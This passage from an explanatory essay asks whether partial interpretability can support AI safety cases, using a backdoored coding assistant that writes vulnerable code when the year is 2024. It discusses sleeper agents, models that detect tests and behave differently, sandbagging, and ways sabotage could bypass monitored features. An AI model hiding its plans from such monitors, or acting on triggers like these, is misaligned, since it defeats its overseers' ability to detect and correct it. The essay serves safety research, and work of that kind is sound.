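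Researchers can avoid the problem if they already suspect what activates the mechanism. On prompts that give the year as 2024, the mechanism in Hubinger and colleagues' model would be active often enough to affect the average, and an explanation that missed it would clearly score badly. Barez and colleagues recommend examining the prompts on which an explanation works worst. This could also expose a mechanism nobody had suspected, if at least one prompt in the sample activates it.

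Any coverage score therefore depends on the choice of prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that an original purpose of reverse-engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. A score on ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations.

### Different explanations of the same behaviour

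A high score is less reassuring when more than one explanation can achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested for this in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. Larger networks might have fewer competing explanations if researchers tested them on more varied tasks, but nobody can list all the candidates to check.

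Sparse autoencoders have the same problem in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained them on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point between runs. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared across runs.

A model's activity alone doesn't determine how to divide it into features. Suppose a model represents "vulnerable code" and "the year is 2024" as two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. When both are present, the activity is their sum. One autoencoder might use two separate features, each at strength 1, and another might use a single feature for the combination, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reproduce the activity perfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength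 of the features, which is 2 for the separate features and about 1.41 for the combined one. This favours the combined feature if the autoencoder has room for it.

An inspector might suspect a hidden trigger after seeing the combined feature but find nothing suspicious in the separate features. Both lists of features describe the same activity, so the inspector can't tell from either one whether later parts of the model respond to the combination. The inspector has to intervene on the model to find out.

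The explanation of a model's part also depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" to the answer when the prompt is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Someone looking only at the inputs might think the neuron had two unrelated functions, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

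How much of a model counts as explained also depends on the unit of analysis. Cammarata found one main function for about 90% of neuron poles, while Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for at most 1.5% of single weights in ordinary models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied much smaller models and used a stricter test, but a safety case that cited only the 90% figure would still give a very different impression from one that cited only the 1.5% figure.

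For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. If every good explanation of a coding assistant includes the same check for input length, a developer can rely on that check without choosing between the explanations. But explanations that agree on every tested prompt can still disagree on others. "The model inserts flaws when the year is 2024" and "the model inserts flaws in any year after 2023" fit the results equally well if researchers tested only 2023 and 2024, but only the second implies that the model will insert flaws in 2025.

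### Can anyone explain the whole model?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had largely stopped pursuing them. The team now starts from a specific safety problem, tries the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on a task that stands in for the problem. One reason for the change was that simple probes had done better than sparse autoencoders in the team's earlier experiments on detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

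A probe can be useful even when researchers understand little of the model, so the pragmatic approach doesn't require high coverage. But it needs realistic test tasks, which are hard to build for behaviour that nobody has seen. Giving up on complete explanations also makes it harder to support a claim that a model contains no mechanism of a certain kind, because a tool built for one problem reveals little about the rest of the model.

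Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that a complete mechanistic explanation of an AI model may be impossible. They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour scientists can't usually predict from a few simple interactions between parts. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of a terabyte-sized model. They point to more than a decade of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, and recommend studying patterns across the whole network instead of starting from its smallest parts.

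The argument about length gives strong reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete explanation in mind. But nobody holds all of a bank's software in mind either, and a safety case needs only the parts of the explanation that bear on its claim. Identifying those parts is the harder problem, because a neural network has few internal boundaries that would let an inspector set the rest aside. The record of disappointments is weaker evidence, because both the tools and the models have changed, and some of the results on neurons are only weeks old.

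Cammarata is the most prominent optimist, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Newsroom America collected mixed reactions to the work. One researcher called it a major moment in the history of science, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

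Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can name, while understanding a model's inner workings also requires knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine on each token. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is still an open question. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are somewhat encouraging. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could make sense of them as a group.

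Predicting a model's behaviour would test the optimists' case better than labelling more neurons. Researchers could use the labels to predict how a model will behave on unusual inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with very long lists, and then run the model to check. If such predictions succeeded across a wide range of behaviour in a large model, Hilton's estimate would be hard to defend. If the predictions failed even though the labels were accurate, researchers would still not understand how the neurons work together.

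AI agents will probably do much of this work. They already write the neuron descriptions and can run experiments on a larger scale than any human team could. That weakens the objection that an explanation must be short enough for a person to read. But a developer who relied on an explanation too long for a person to read would be trusting agents to notice the important part, and would need to know how often they miss something.

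## Which safety claims can partial understanding support?

Some safety claims about a coding assistant hold no matter what the unexplained parts of the model do, while others are almost entirely about those parts. The table sorts five claims by what they require of the unexplained parts.

| Claim | Example for the coding assistant | What it requires of the unexplained parts |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw is present | The assistant writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 | Nothing |
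| A named mechanism is absent | Nothing in the assistant makes it write vulnerable code in response to a date | They contain no mechanism of that description |
| A dangerous behaviour must pass through a known component | The assistant can't deliberately write a flaw unless a known feature is active | They offer no way round the component |
| A new version differs from an assessed one only in understood ways | The new assistant is the old one plus knowledge of a new library | They are unchanged and react safely to what is new |
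| Nothing dangerous exists anywhere | The assistant never deliberately writes a flaw | They are harmless on every input |

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Understanding one mechanism is enough to show that a model has a flaw. Suppose researchers found the mechanism that makes Hubinger and colleagues' model write vulnerable code when the year is 2024, and the model stopped doing so when they switched the mechanism off. The claim that this model never deliberately writes vulnerable code would then be false, however little they understood about the rest of it. The only exception would be if the unexplained parts cancelled the mechanism before it affected the code, which the researchers could check by giving the model a prompt that says the year is 2024.

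A discovery like this usually defeats a safety case. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". That seems right for an open-ended search, but failing to find something specific can be more informative. To look for a date trigger, researchers could give the assistant thousands of pairs of prompts that differ only in the date, find the activity that changes, and check whether any of it affects the safety of the code. If this search reliably finds date triggers that other researchers have planted, finding none in the assistant is fair evidence that it has none.

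This rules out only mechanisms that fit the description. The assistant might instead react to a customer's name, or to a 2024 news story that never mentions the year. A broader description covers more of these possibilities but makes the search harder. Ruling out the broadest one, "any trigger at all", amounts to claiming that nothing dangerous exists anywhere.

### Claims about everything else

A developer who has assessed one version of the assistant might use model diffing to argue that the next version differs only in understood ways. Even a complete list of the differences would not be enough, because an unchanged part can respond badly to a change elsewhere. Suppose the old assistant had a mechanism for inserting flaws into code that uses a certain payment library, but had never done so because it didn't know the library. The developer then teaches it the library. Diffing would show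 only harmless new knowledge, but the assistant would start inserting flaws. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding can fail unexpectedly, and this is one way that could happen.

To claim that nothing dangerous exists anywhere, a developer needs either an explanation of everything or a limit on what the unexplained parts can do. Average coverage scores provide neither, since a rare mechanism barely affects them. To see how a limit would work, suppose the assistant is choosing between a safe line of code and a vulnerable one, and write the gap between its scores for them as

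gap = g + r

Here g is how strongly the explained parts favour the safe line, and r is the effect of everything else. If researchers can prove that r is never below −b, the assistant will choose the safe line whenever g is greater than b. With g = 5 and b = 3, it always chooses the safe line, even if nobody knows what the unexplained parts are for. If b were 50 instead, the proof would not guarantee that choice. The limit also has to cover indirect effects, because unexplained parts can change the input that the explained parts receive.

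### When a behaviour must pass through a known component

Partial understanding is most useful for a safety case when a dangerous behaviour cannot occur without a component that researchers have identified. They can then monitor that component for the behaviour without having to understand the rest of the model.

All of the coding assistant's deliberate flaws may pass through one internal feature that researchers could monitor. By the earlier definition of "deliberately", every such flaw involves some internal marker of vulnerability, whether a date or a customer's name triggered it. If researchers found the marker, the developer could hold back any change the assistant wrote while it was active, without having to list or explain the triggers. There would be false alarms, because the marker would probably also be active when the assistant was fixing someone else's vulnerable code.

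But the definition guarantees only that there is a marker. It doesn't guarantee that there is only one, or that researchers have found it. The number of flaws that escape is

escaped flaws = N × [(1 − q) × m + q]

where N is the number of deliberate flaws the assistant would write, q is the share that avoid the known feature, and m is the share of the others that the monitor misses. Suppose N is 1,000 a year, q is 2% and m is 0.5%. The monitor misses about five of the 980 flaws that pass through the feature, and all 20 of those that go round it. That makes 25, when the developer tolerates ten. Perfecting the monitor would reduce the total only to 20, so the developer would do better to look for the other route.

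Some interventions support the argument much better than others. If turning the feature up produces flaws, the feature can cause them, but other things might cause them too. It is better evidence if turning the feature off stops a model from writing flaws, although turning it off completely may disrupt the model in other ways. A more precise test uses two prompts that differ only in the year. Researchers run the 2024 prompt but hold the feature at the value it had in the 2023 run, while the rest of the model still receives the later date. If the code is now safe, the date was affecting it through the feature, but if the flaw remains, the date can also affect the code by another route.

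These tests cover only the prompts that researchers try, so researchers should also search for counterexamples. An AI agent could try millions of prompts to get the assistant to write a flaw while the feature is held off. Researchers should also retest the rest of the model with the feature off, because most of GPT-2 small's backup heads showed their importance only after the primary heads were removed. In the most demanding intervention, researchers set everything outside the component to the worst possible values and check that the behaviour still can't occur. Passing would rule out every alternative route, but researchers have managed such worst-case calculations only for very small models.

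Most of these tests also need a model that writes flaws. If the assistant has never written one, the developer has to train a copy to do so and hope that the copy uses the same internal process that would produce a naturally arising flaw.

An alternative route could take several forms. Other pathways in the network might carry the same signal, as backup heads can. The assistant might represent vulnerable code differently, for example as "code that the customer's scanner will accept". The route could also run outside the network, through the code the assistant writes. An assistant that works on a project for days could write a harmless-looking function without an input check, then later write another that passes it unchecked input. Neither change would necessarily activate the feature strongly. Training can also create new routes, because penalising a model for activity in the known feature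 rewards it for producing the same flaw without that activity.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a wider component. Everything that affects the next token must pass through the running total at the model's last layer, which makes that total a bottleneck. But it consists of thousands of numbers that reflect everything the model is doing, and a marker of vulnerability could take almost any form in them. The code itself is another bottleneck, and human reviewers already inspect it. A single feature is easier to read than either bottleneck, but it is also easier to bypass.

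Developers already rely on a similar argument when they monitor a model's written reasoning. If a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to work out silently, it has to appear in the text. This argument is getting weaker as models do more of their thinking outside the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and towards work such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words.

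### Proofs that use partial understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a guarantee remains when researchers understand only part of a model. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. All had the same design, with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, but started training from different random values. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

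The models solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Gross and colleagues also found small signals that seemed to do nothing useful. For instance, the order of the numbers slightly affected the attention each one received, but removing this effect barely changed the accuracy.

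Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by how much computation the program needs, and its tightness by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one. They have to assume the worst about any part of the model that a proof doesn't explain. They call this pessimal ablation because it is like replacing the unexplained parts with whatever would reduce accuracy most.

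The longest proof requires no understanding of the model, because it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the right answers. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If neither 12 nor 7 can cause a wrong answer when it appears without the other, the two together can't cause one either. The program can therefore cover the input 12, 40, 7, 31 by checking only simpler inputs, such as 12, 40, 12, 31 and 7, 40, 7, 31. These simpler inputs each contain at most three different numbers, and checking them can cover a very large number of other inputs.

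| What the proof does | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also considers some parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same without correcting for what those parts share | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replaces two parts with simplified versions | 2 million | 61.0% |
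| Does the same with a cruder limit on what the simplified versions leave out | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the difference between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from what the proof leaves out. A guarantee of 70.2% does not mean that the models get 30% of inputs wrong. Checking only the simpler inputs reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by only a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

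Considering parts separately weakens the guarantee because their worst cases may never occur together. Suppose two parts respond to the same number. When the number is small, one part adds 5 points to the right answer and the other subtracts 3. When it is large, they swap roles. The total is always 2, but a proof that adds up each part's worst case gets −6. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by separating out what the parts have in common, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

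A more faithful explanation also gave a better guarantee for the same amount of computation. Several of the proofs assume that how much a model attends to a number depends only on the number's size, which is very nearly true. The models that fitted this assumption most closely tended to get the tightest guarantees. Researchers can therefore measure the benefit of faithfulness here, which they can't do when they judge an explanation by whether it seems convincing.

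### How small errors add up

The main obstacle to such proofs is that small errors accumulate. In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. Simplifying the product introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee too loose to be useful.

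This problem would be much worse in larger models. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 1, but in the worst case they total 10. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If a proof has to allow for each of 40 layers doubling an error, an error of a thousandth of a point could become a billion points. That almost never happens in practice, but the proof has to show why it can't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand.

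A proof about the coding assistant would also have to guarantee that 99.9999% of changes contain no deliberate flaw, because the developer tolerates only one flaw per million changes. A guarantee of 95.3% would allow 47,000 flaws per million. The proof would need mathematical definitions of a deliberate flaw and of the prompts users send, whereas "output the largest number" is already precise.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a model. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guarantee, so a vague or wrong explanation scores badly. Testing explanations may be the most practical use of compact proofs for now. Complete explanations are still rare even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* describes a set of test networks from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit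 research group whose researchers think the largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Gross and colleagues needed less than full understanding for a useful guarantee, but commercial models have billions of parameters or more.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case assumptions with assumptions about what typically happens. ARC has built its research programme around this idea. It uses heuristic arguments, in which researchers assume that parts of a calculation are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. The resulting estimate could be wrong, but small unrelated errors can cancel out.

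The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three things to happen at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately with about three million trials in total.

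For the coding assistant, the three conditions might be that it encounters a trigger, chooses a kind of flaw that reviewers seldom notice, and disguises it. If a single hidden mechanism causes all three, the true probability of them occurring together could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An unexplained connection can therefore make a heuristic estimate far too optimistic, whereas it can weaken a proof's guarantee but not make it false.

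ARC therefore wants an explanation to include every connection that matters. It describes its goal as full understanding by an algorithm, in contrast to the partial understanding by humans that most interpretability research pursues. The explanation could be as long as the model and just as unreadable, because a program would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC sets the following standard for the result:

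(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

The program has to reach this accuracy in roughly the time it takes to run the model on 1/ε² inputs. Averaging the model's output on that many random inputs gives the same expected squared error, so the program must do at least as well as random testing does in the same computing time. An explanation could meet this standard by just stating the answer, so ARC also requires it to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the model. If the estimates are worse than those from random testing, the explanation has missed something. This check works for common events, but a reasonable number of tests can't establish whether an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is right.

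In 2025, ARC met this standard for several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Language models are further from meeting the standard. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Methods based on the models' internal activity did better than random testing, but the best methods ran the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

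ARC's main result of 2026 concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. The method starts with the average of each input number, how much it varies and how pairs of these numbers vary together. It uses these statistics and the weights to calculate the same statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output. Tracking how larger groups of numbers vary together makes the estimate more accurate. The paper proves that, for certain networks of fixed depth and for small enough errors, the best version of the method is faster than random testing by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer.

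In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. With about the computation needed to test N inputs, it could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30%, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. If N were a million, that would be an event with a probability of one in 100 million, which a million random tests would almost certainly miss.

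This is the kind of evidence a safety case needs about rare flaws, but it does not yet apply to any useful model. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden trigger to find. The method also relies on the numbers in such networks nearly following a bell curve, and training can create important patterns that don't. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to deal with this. A program would record each piece of structure as the model acquired it during training, then use the record to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The developer would then train the model to reduce that probability.

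### Christiano's case for reading the weights

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and executive director, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, with three talks on alignment, keeping control of self-improving AI, and governance (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In a later lecture, he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them. He also said that they already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

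If a model can recognise tests, a developer can't learn how the untested parts of the model behave just by running more tests, since it may behave differently when the tests stop. An estimate calculated from the weights avoids this problem because the model isn't run, so it has no test to recognise. But the calculation needs an accurate description of the inputs the model will receive in use. If the description left out 2024 dates, for example, the estimate would miss behaviour triggered by those dates.

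Henry reports that, in the second lecture, Christiano called for independent verification that developers are managing the risks adequately. Calculations from weights would also help with this, because an outside inspector with access to the model could repeat them without relying on the developer's choice of tests.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The other is that finding the explanation for what a network does isn't much harder than training the network, which he rates at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. The work is still worth pursuing if the alternatives are as poor as he thinks. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that no single current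 approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

A safety case written today can't rely on a method with a 10% chance of working later. The first bet also matters for interpretability in general. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the field can succeed only if a conjecture called explanatory optimism is true.

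### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

ARC has also proposed using explanations to flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. For the coding assistant, the developer would start with code changes it trusts, such as 100,000 that experts had carefully reviewed, and look for an explanation of why the assistant wrote safe code in those cases. A program would then check whether the same explanation accounted for each new change. If a change depended heavily on activity that had played no part in the trusted cases, the program would flag it, even if the code looked ordinary.

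If the trusted changes all came from 2023, this could catch the model that writes vulnerable code in 2024. The year would start to influence the code in a new way, and the program would detect this even if nobody had thought of date triggers. The developer would also only have to show that a particular change came about in a familiar way, not that every flaw passes through a known component. The unexplained parts could contain anything, as long as they had little effect on that change.

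However, the method inherits any flaws in the trusted changes. If some of them came from 2024 and the experts missed the vulnerabilities, the program would treat the trigger as normal. It would also flag harmless new behavior, such as the assistant's first attempts at a new programming language. If it flagged 1% of ten million changes a year, reviewers would have to read 100,000. The explanation also has to be nearly complete. If a fifth of what produced the trusted changes is unexplained, the program has to accept some unexplained activity behind every new change, and it could miss a flaw caused by that activity.

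Christiano writes that nobody can currently tell from a model's activations that it is failing. This is too strong for failures that researchers can describe in advance, since simple probes already detect some signs of harmful intent. It is more accurate for failures that nobody has thought to describe, which anomaly detection is meant to catch. ARC has done little recent work on the related idea of training models according to the causes of their good behaviour, because it can't yet find the explanations this would require.

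## What would a safety case built on interpretability say?

In November 2024, Anthropic published an outline of a safety case that relies on monitoring what happens inside a model, one of three outlines in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The sketch describes models at that level as able to contribute to catastrophic misuse (such as biological or cyber attacks), copy themselves in the real world, or do AI research on their own.

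All three sketches concern sabotage, where a model deliberately works against its developer or weakens the checks on its own behaviour. In the first, the developer looks for signs of sabotage in the model's internal activity, because a capable model intent on sabotage could behave well during tests. In the second, the developer assumes the model may be malign and limits the harm it could do. In the third, the developer checks whether training rewards deception. Grosse offers the sketches as hypothetical examples rather than company policy, and thinks none fully succeeds.

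### The argument of the sketch

The interpretability sketch has to support the claim that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without triggering an alarm and a detailed analysis of the session. This amounts to claiming that dangerous behaviour must pass through known components. The argument has roughly five steps.

1. Researchers use sparse autoencoders or a similar tool to find features linked to deception, malign planning and harmful intent.
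2. They sort the features. A feature of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts.
3. The developer monitors these features while people use the model. If those of high concern are active more than a handful of times, inside the company or outside it, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
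4. Researchers turn features up and down to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes that someone is testing it.
5. One team deliberately trains misaligned models that try to evade these checks, and the developer sees whether the checks catch them.

For the coding assistant, a feature that represents the intention to insert a vulnerability without the user noticing might be of high concern. The feature that marks vulnerable code would be of only medium concern, because it would also be active whenever the assistant fixed someone else's mistake.

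The withdrawal rule allows very few false alarms. The assistant in the earlier example writes about five billion tokens a year. If a handful means five, a feature that is wrongly active on one token in a billion would reach that limit in a year. An error rate of one in a million, which would be excellent for most purposes, would produce 5,000 false alarms. Researchers could count only very strong activity, but then they might miss a real plan. Withdrawing a popular model is also expensive, so a developer would be tempted to explain away the sixth alarm. The rule would be more credible if the developer specified in advance what counts as an alarm and who decides.

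The steering tests in the fourth step check whether the model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Suppose the assistant writes no deliberate flaws in 10,000 test tasks. Researchers could rerun the tasks while suppressing the features that represent being tested. If the assistant still writes no deliberate flaws, they have better reason to expect the same in ordinary use.

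Interpretability can also weaken a safety case. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes a test that subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. Some of that rise could be a side effect, since pushing a model's activations outside their normal range can make it behave oddly. Pushing equally hard in a random direction would help show how much of the rise is a side effect.

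Steering is attractive because perfectly realistic tests are hard to build. One commenter on the sketch gave the example of a user asking a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on analytic number theory, a request that a tester would find very hard to fake. Steering also requires less understanding than the monitoring, since researchers have to locate only one belief. But the model may represent that belief in several places, and suppressing it in one place might leave the model just as suspicious.

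The fifth step gives the developer a measured detection rate, but only for the kinds of misaligned model that the first team thought to build.

### Finding features that are almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. Such a feature is, by definition, almost never active in ordinary use, and a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of the inputs it is trained on. The autoencoder can also miss features that are active only occasionally, as Templeton and colleagues found with rare concepts.

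Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways round this. Researchers could look for the feature in a version of the model from before its safety training and hope that it means the same thing in the final version. They could record the model's internal activity as it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce, or disturb that activity until the model misbehaves. They could also tell it to misbehave, but a model that is safe to release should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to.

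All of these methods find the feature in one setting, but it must then work in another. A model that reads about someone else's sabotage may represent it as a topic, as it would when reading a spy novel, and represent its own plans differently. Features of medium concern are easier because the model also uses them in harmless situations. For instance, a deception feature learned from the model's lies while playing a shady car salesman might also be active when it assures a user that code with a hidden back door is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could collect enough evidence to consider such a transfer likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

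Grosse replied that finding these features was an open problem and might not be possible. If no single feature is a reliable enough sign of bad intent, the monitor could use circuits or a combination of features. For example, it could raise an alarm when the feature for a harmful plan is active and the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not.

A rule like that could greatly reduce false alarms, by a factor of a hundred if fiction caused 99% of them. But it would miss real sabotage whenever the model represented the sabotage as a scene in a story, so the developer would have to find out how often that happens.

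The same problem affects the misaligned models needed for validation. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could easily make some by poisoning training data, but that a realistic schemer, a model that hides its own aims while pursuing them, would be hard to produce. Researchers could instead wait for a real schemer to appear and study it, which he called "a risky game to be playing". Grosse took no position on where these models should come from.

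### The steps without a justification

The monitor fails if a model can keep a known feature inactive while still carrying out the plan that the feature represents. Grosse says developers should not train the model against the features that the safety case uses, so the model should never receive a signal about which thoughts trigger the monitor. Grosse claims that hiding its activity without that signal would take abilities far beyond what is plausible, but acknowledges in a note that the sketch doesn't support this claim, that a real safety case would have to, and that Anthropic had no clear picture of what the justification would look like.

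Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a way to test this. Anthropic had found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating that feature as little as possible, measure how well it does, and check whether larger models do better.

This would at least replace an intuition with a measurement. It would be most informative if the guide still had to describe the bridge, because a saboteur has to keep using the concept it is hiding. If models failed even after practice, that would support Grosse's assumption but not prove it, since a model could fail on purpose to hide the ability.

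Grosse also concedes that models deliberately misaligned by researchers may not represent how misalignment would really arise, which weakens the evidence for the main claim. One reader objected that switching off a feature can show that it contributes to sabotage in the models tested, but not that sabotage is impossible without it. The reader added that more capable models would probably find more ways to commit sabotage without the feature.

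Another commenter would find the feature persuasive only if it were necessary for every act of sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of misaligned models, and if researchers had found it with very little tuning on those acts. In that case, the commenter would be at least 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt, and thought it could cut the risk more than fivefold if the developer shut the model down once it was caught. However, the commenter doubted that researchers would find such a feature, and worried that the misaligned models might coordinate to use one particular feature to mislead the researchers.

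A fivefold reduction is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the model is "unable" to commit sabotage. If the monitor catches 80% of the coding assistant's deliberate flaws, the developer stays within its limit of ten a year only if the assistant attempts 50 or fewer. The safety case still needs evidence about how often the assistant would try.

Anthropic said that before a later report on a real model, it had published sketches but never prepared a complete case of this kind. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how work on that report exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

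### Proposals that need less understanding, or more

A developer can write a safety case without looking inside the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

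Internal evidence matters most for the argument that the coding assistant is trustworthy. The other arguments have their own difficulties. The claim that the assistant is too weak to write a flaw that reviewers would miss stops being true as the assistant improves. Control is harder when the code runs on other people's computers. Relying on AI advisers requires showing that the advisers are trustworthy.

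In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic proposes using interpretability as one of several largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model and then correct it. Interpretability can be less reliable here than in Grosse's sketch, because no single check has to work every time. Three checks that each miss 30% of misaligned models would together miss 2.7% if they were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same models. An interpretability tool with a modest detection rate could therefore be worth including if it caught misaligned models that pass the behavioural tests.

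The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes between using interpretability only to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment as well. To rely on detection, a developer needs evidence that the detector is accurate, for example from a red team that tries to defeat it. Removal requires more understanding. For example, if the developer disables a model's mechanism for writing security flaws, it also has to show that no backup mechanism will take over.

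*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims that governments now want developers to make. It compares what legal and voluntary rules presume with what an outside verifier has enough access to check. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework requires access only to a model's behaviour. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, implicitly requires access to a model's internals to check claims about catastrophic capabilities, but the access that developers grant voluntarily mostly supports behavioural tests.

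The paper recommends limiting the weight that legal texts give to behavioural evidence and adding three kinds of internal evidence: simple probes, experiments that swap activity between runs, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Researchers can already produce all three with partial understanding, so the proposal is practical. But a developer could satisfy a rule that required "a probe" with one for a property that is easy to detect, so the rule would have to specify the property and the detection rate.

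*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets a much more demanding standard, with eight requirements that together describe a procedure. Experts in the relevant field define the safety property. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and check that they have found the right ones. They then translate the explanation into terms the experts use and estimate its coverage. If they correct a fault, they verify that the correction persists and look for side effects.

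For the coding assistant, security engineers would define what counts as a deliberate flaw, and auditors would trace how the model decides whether to check a user's input. The auditors might report that their explanation accounts for this decision in 95% of the database code they tested. The engineers could then judge whether the other 5% matters.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically at scale, and they can't translate explanations faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. A claim that a model lacks something requires both abilities. Sharkey and colleagues also list as an open problem whether anyone can verify that a model lacks a specific harmful mechanism.

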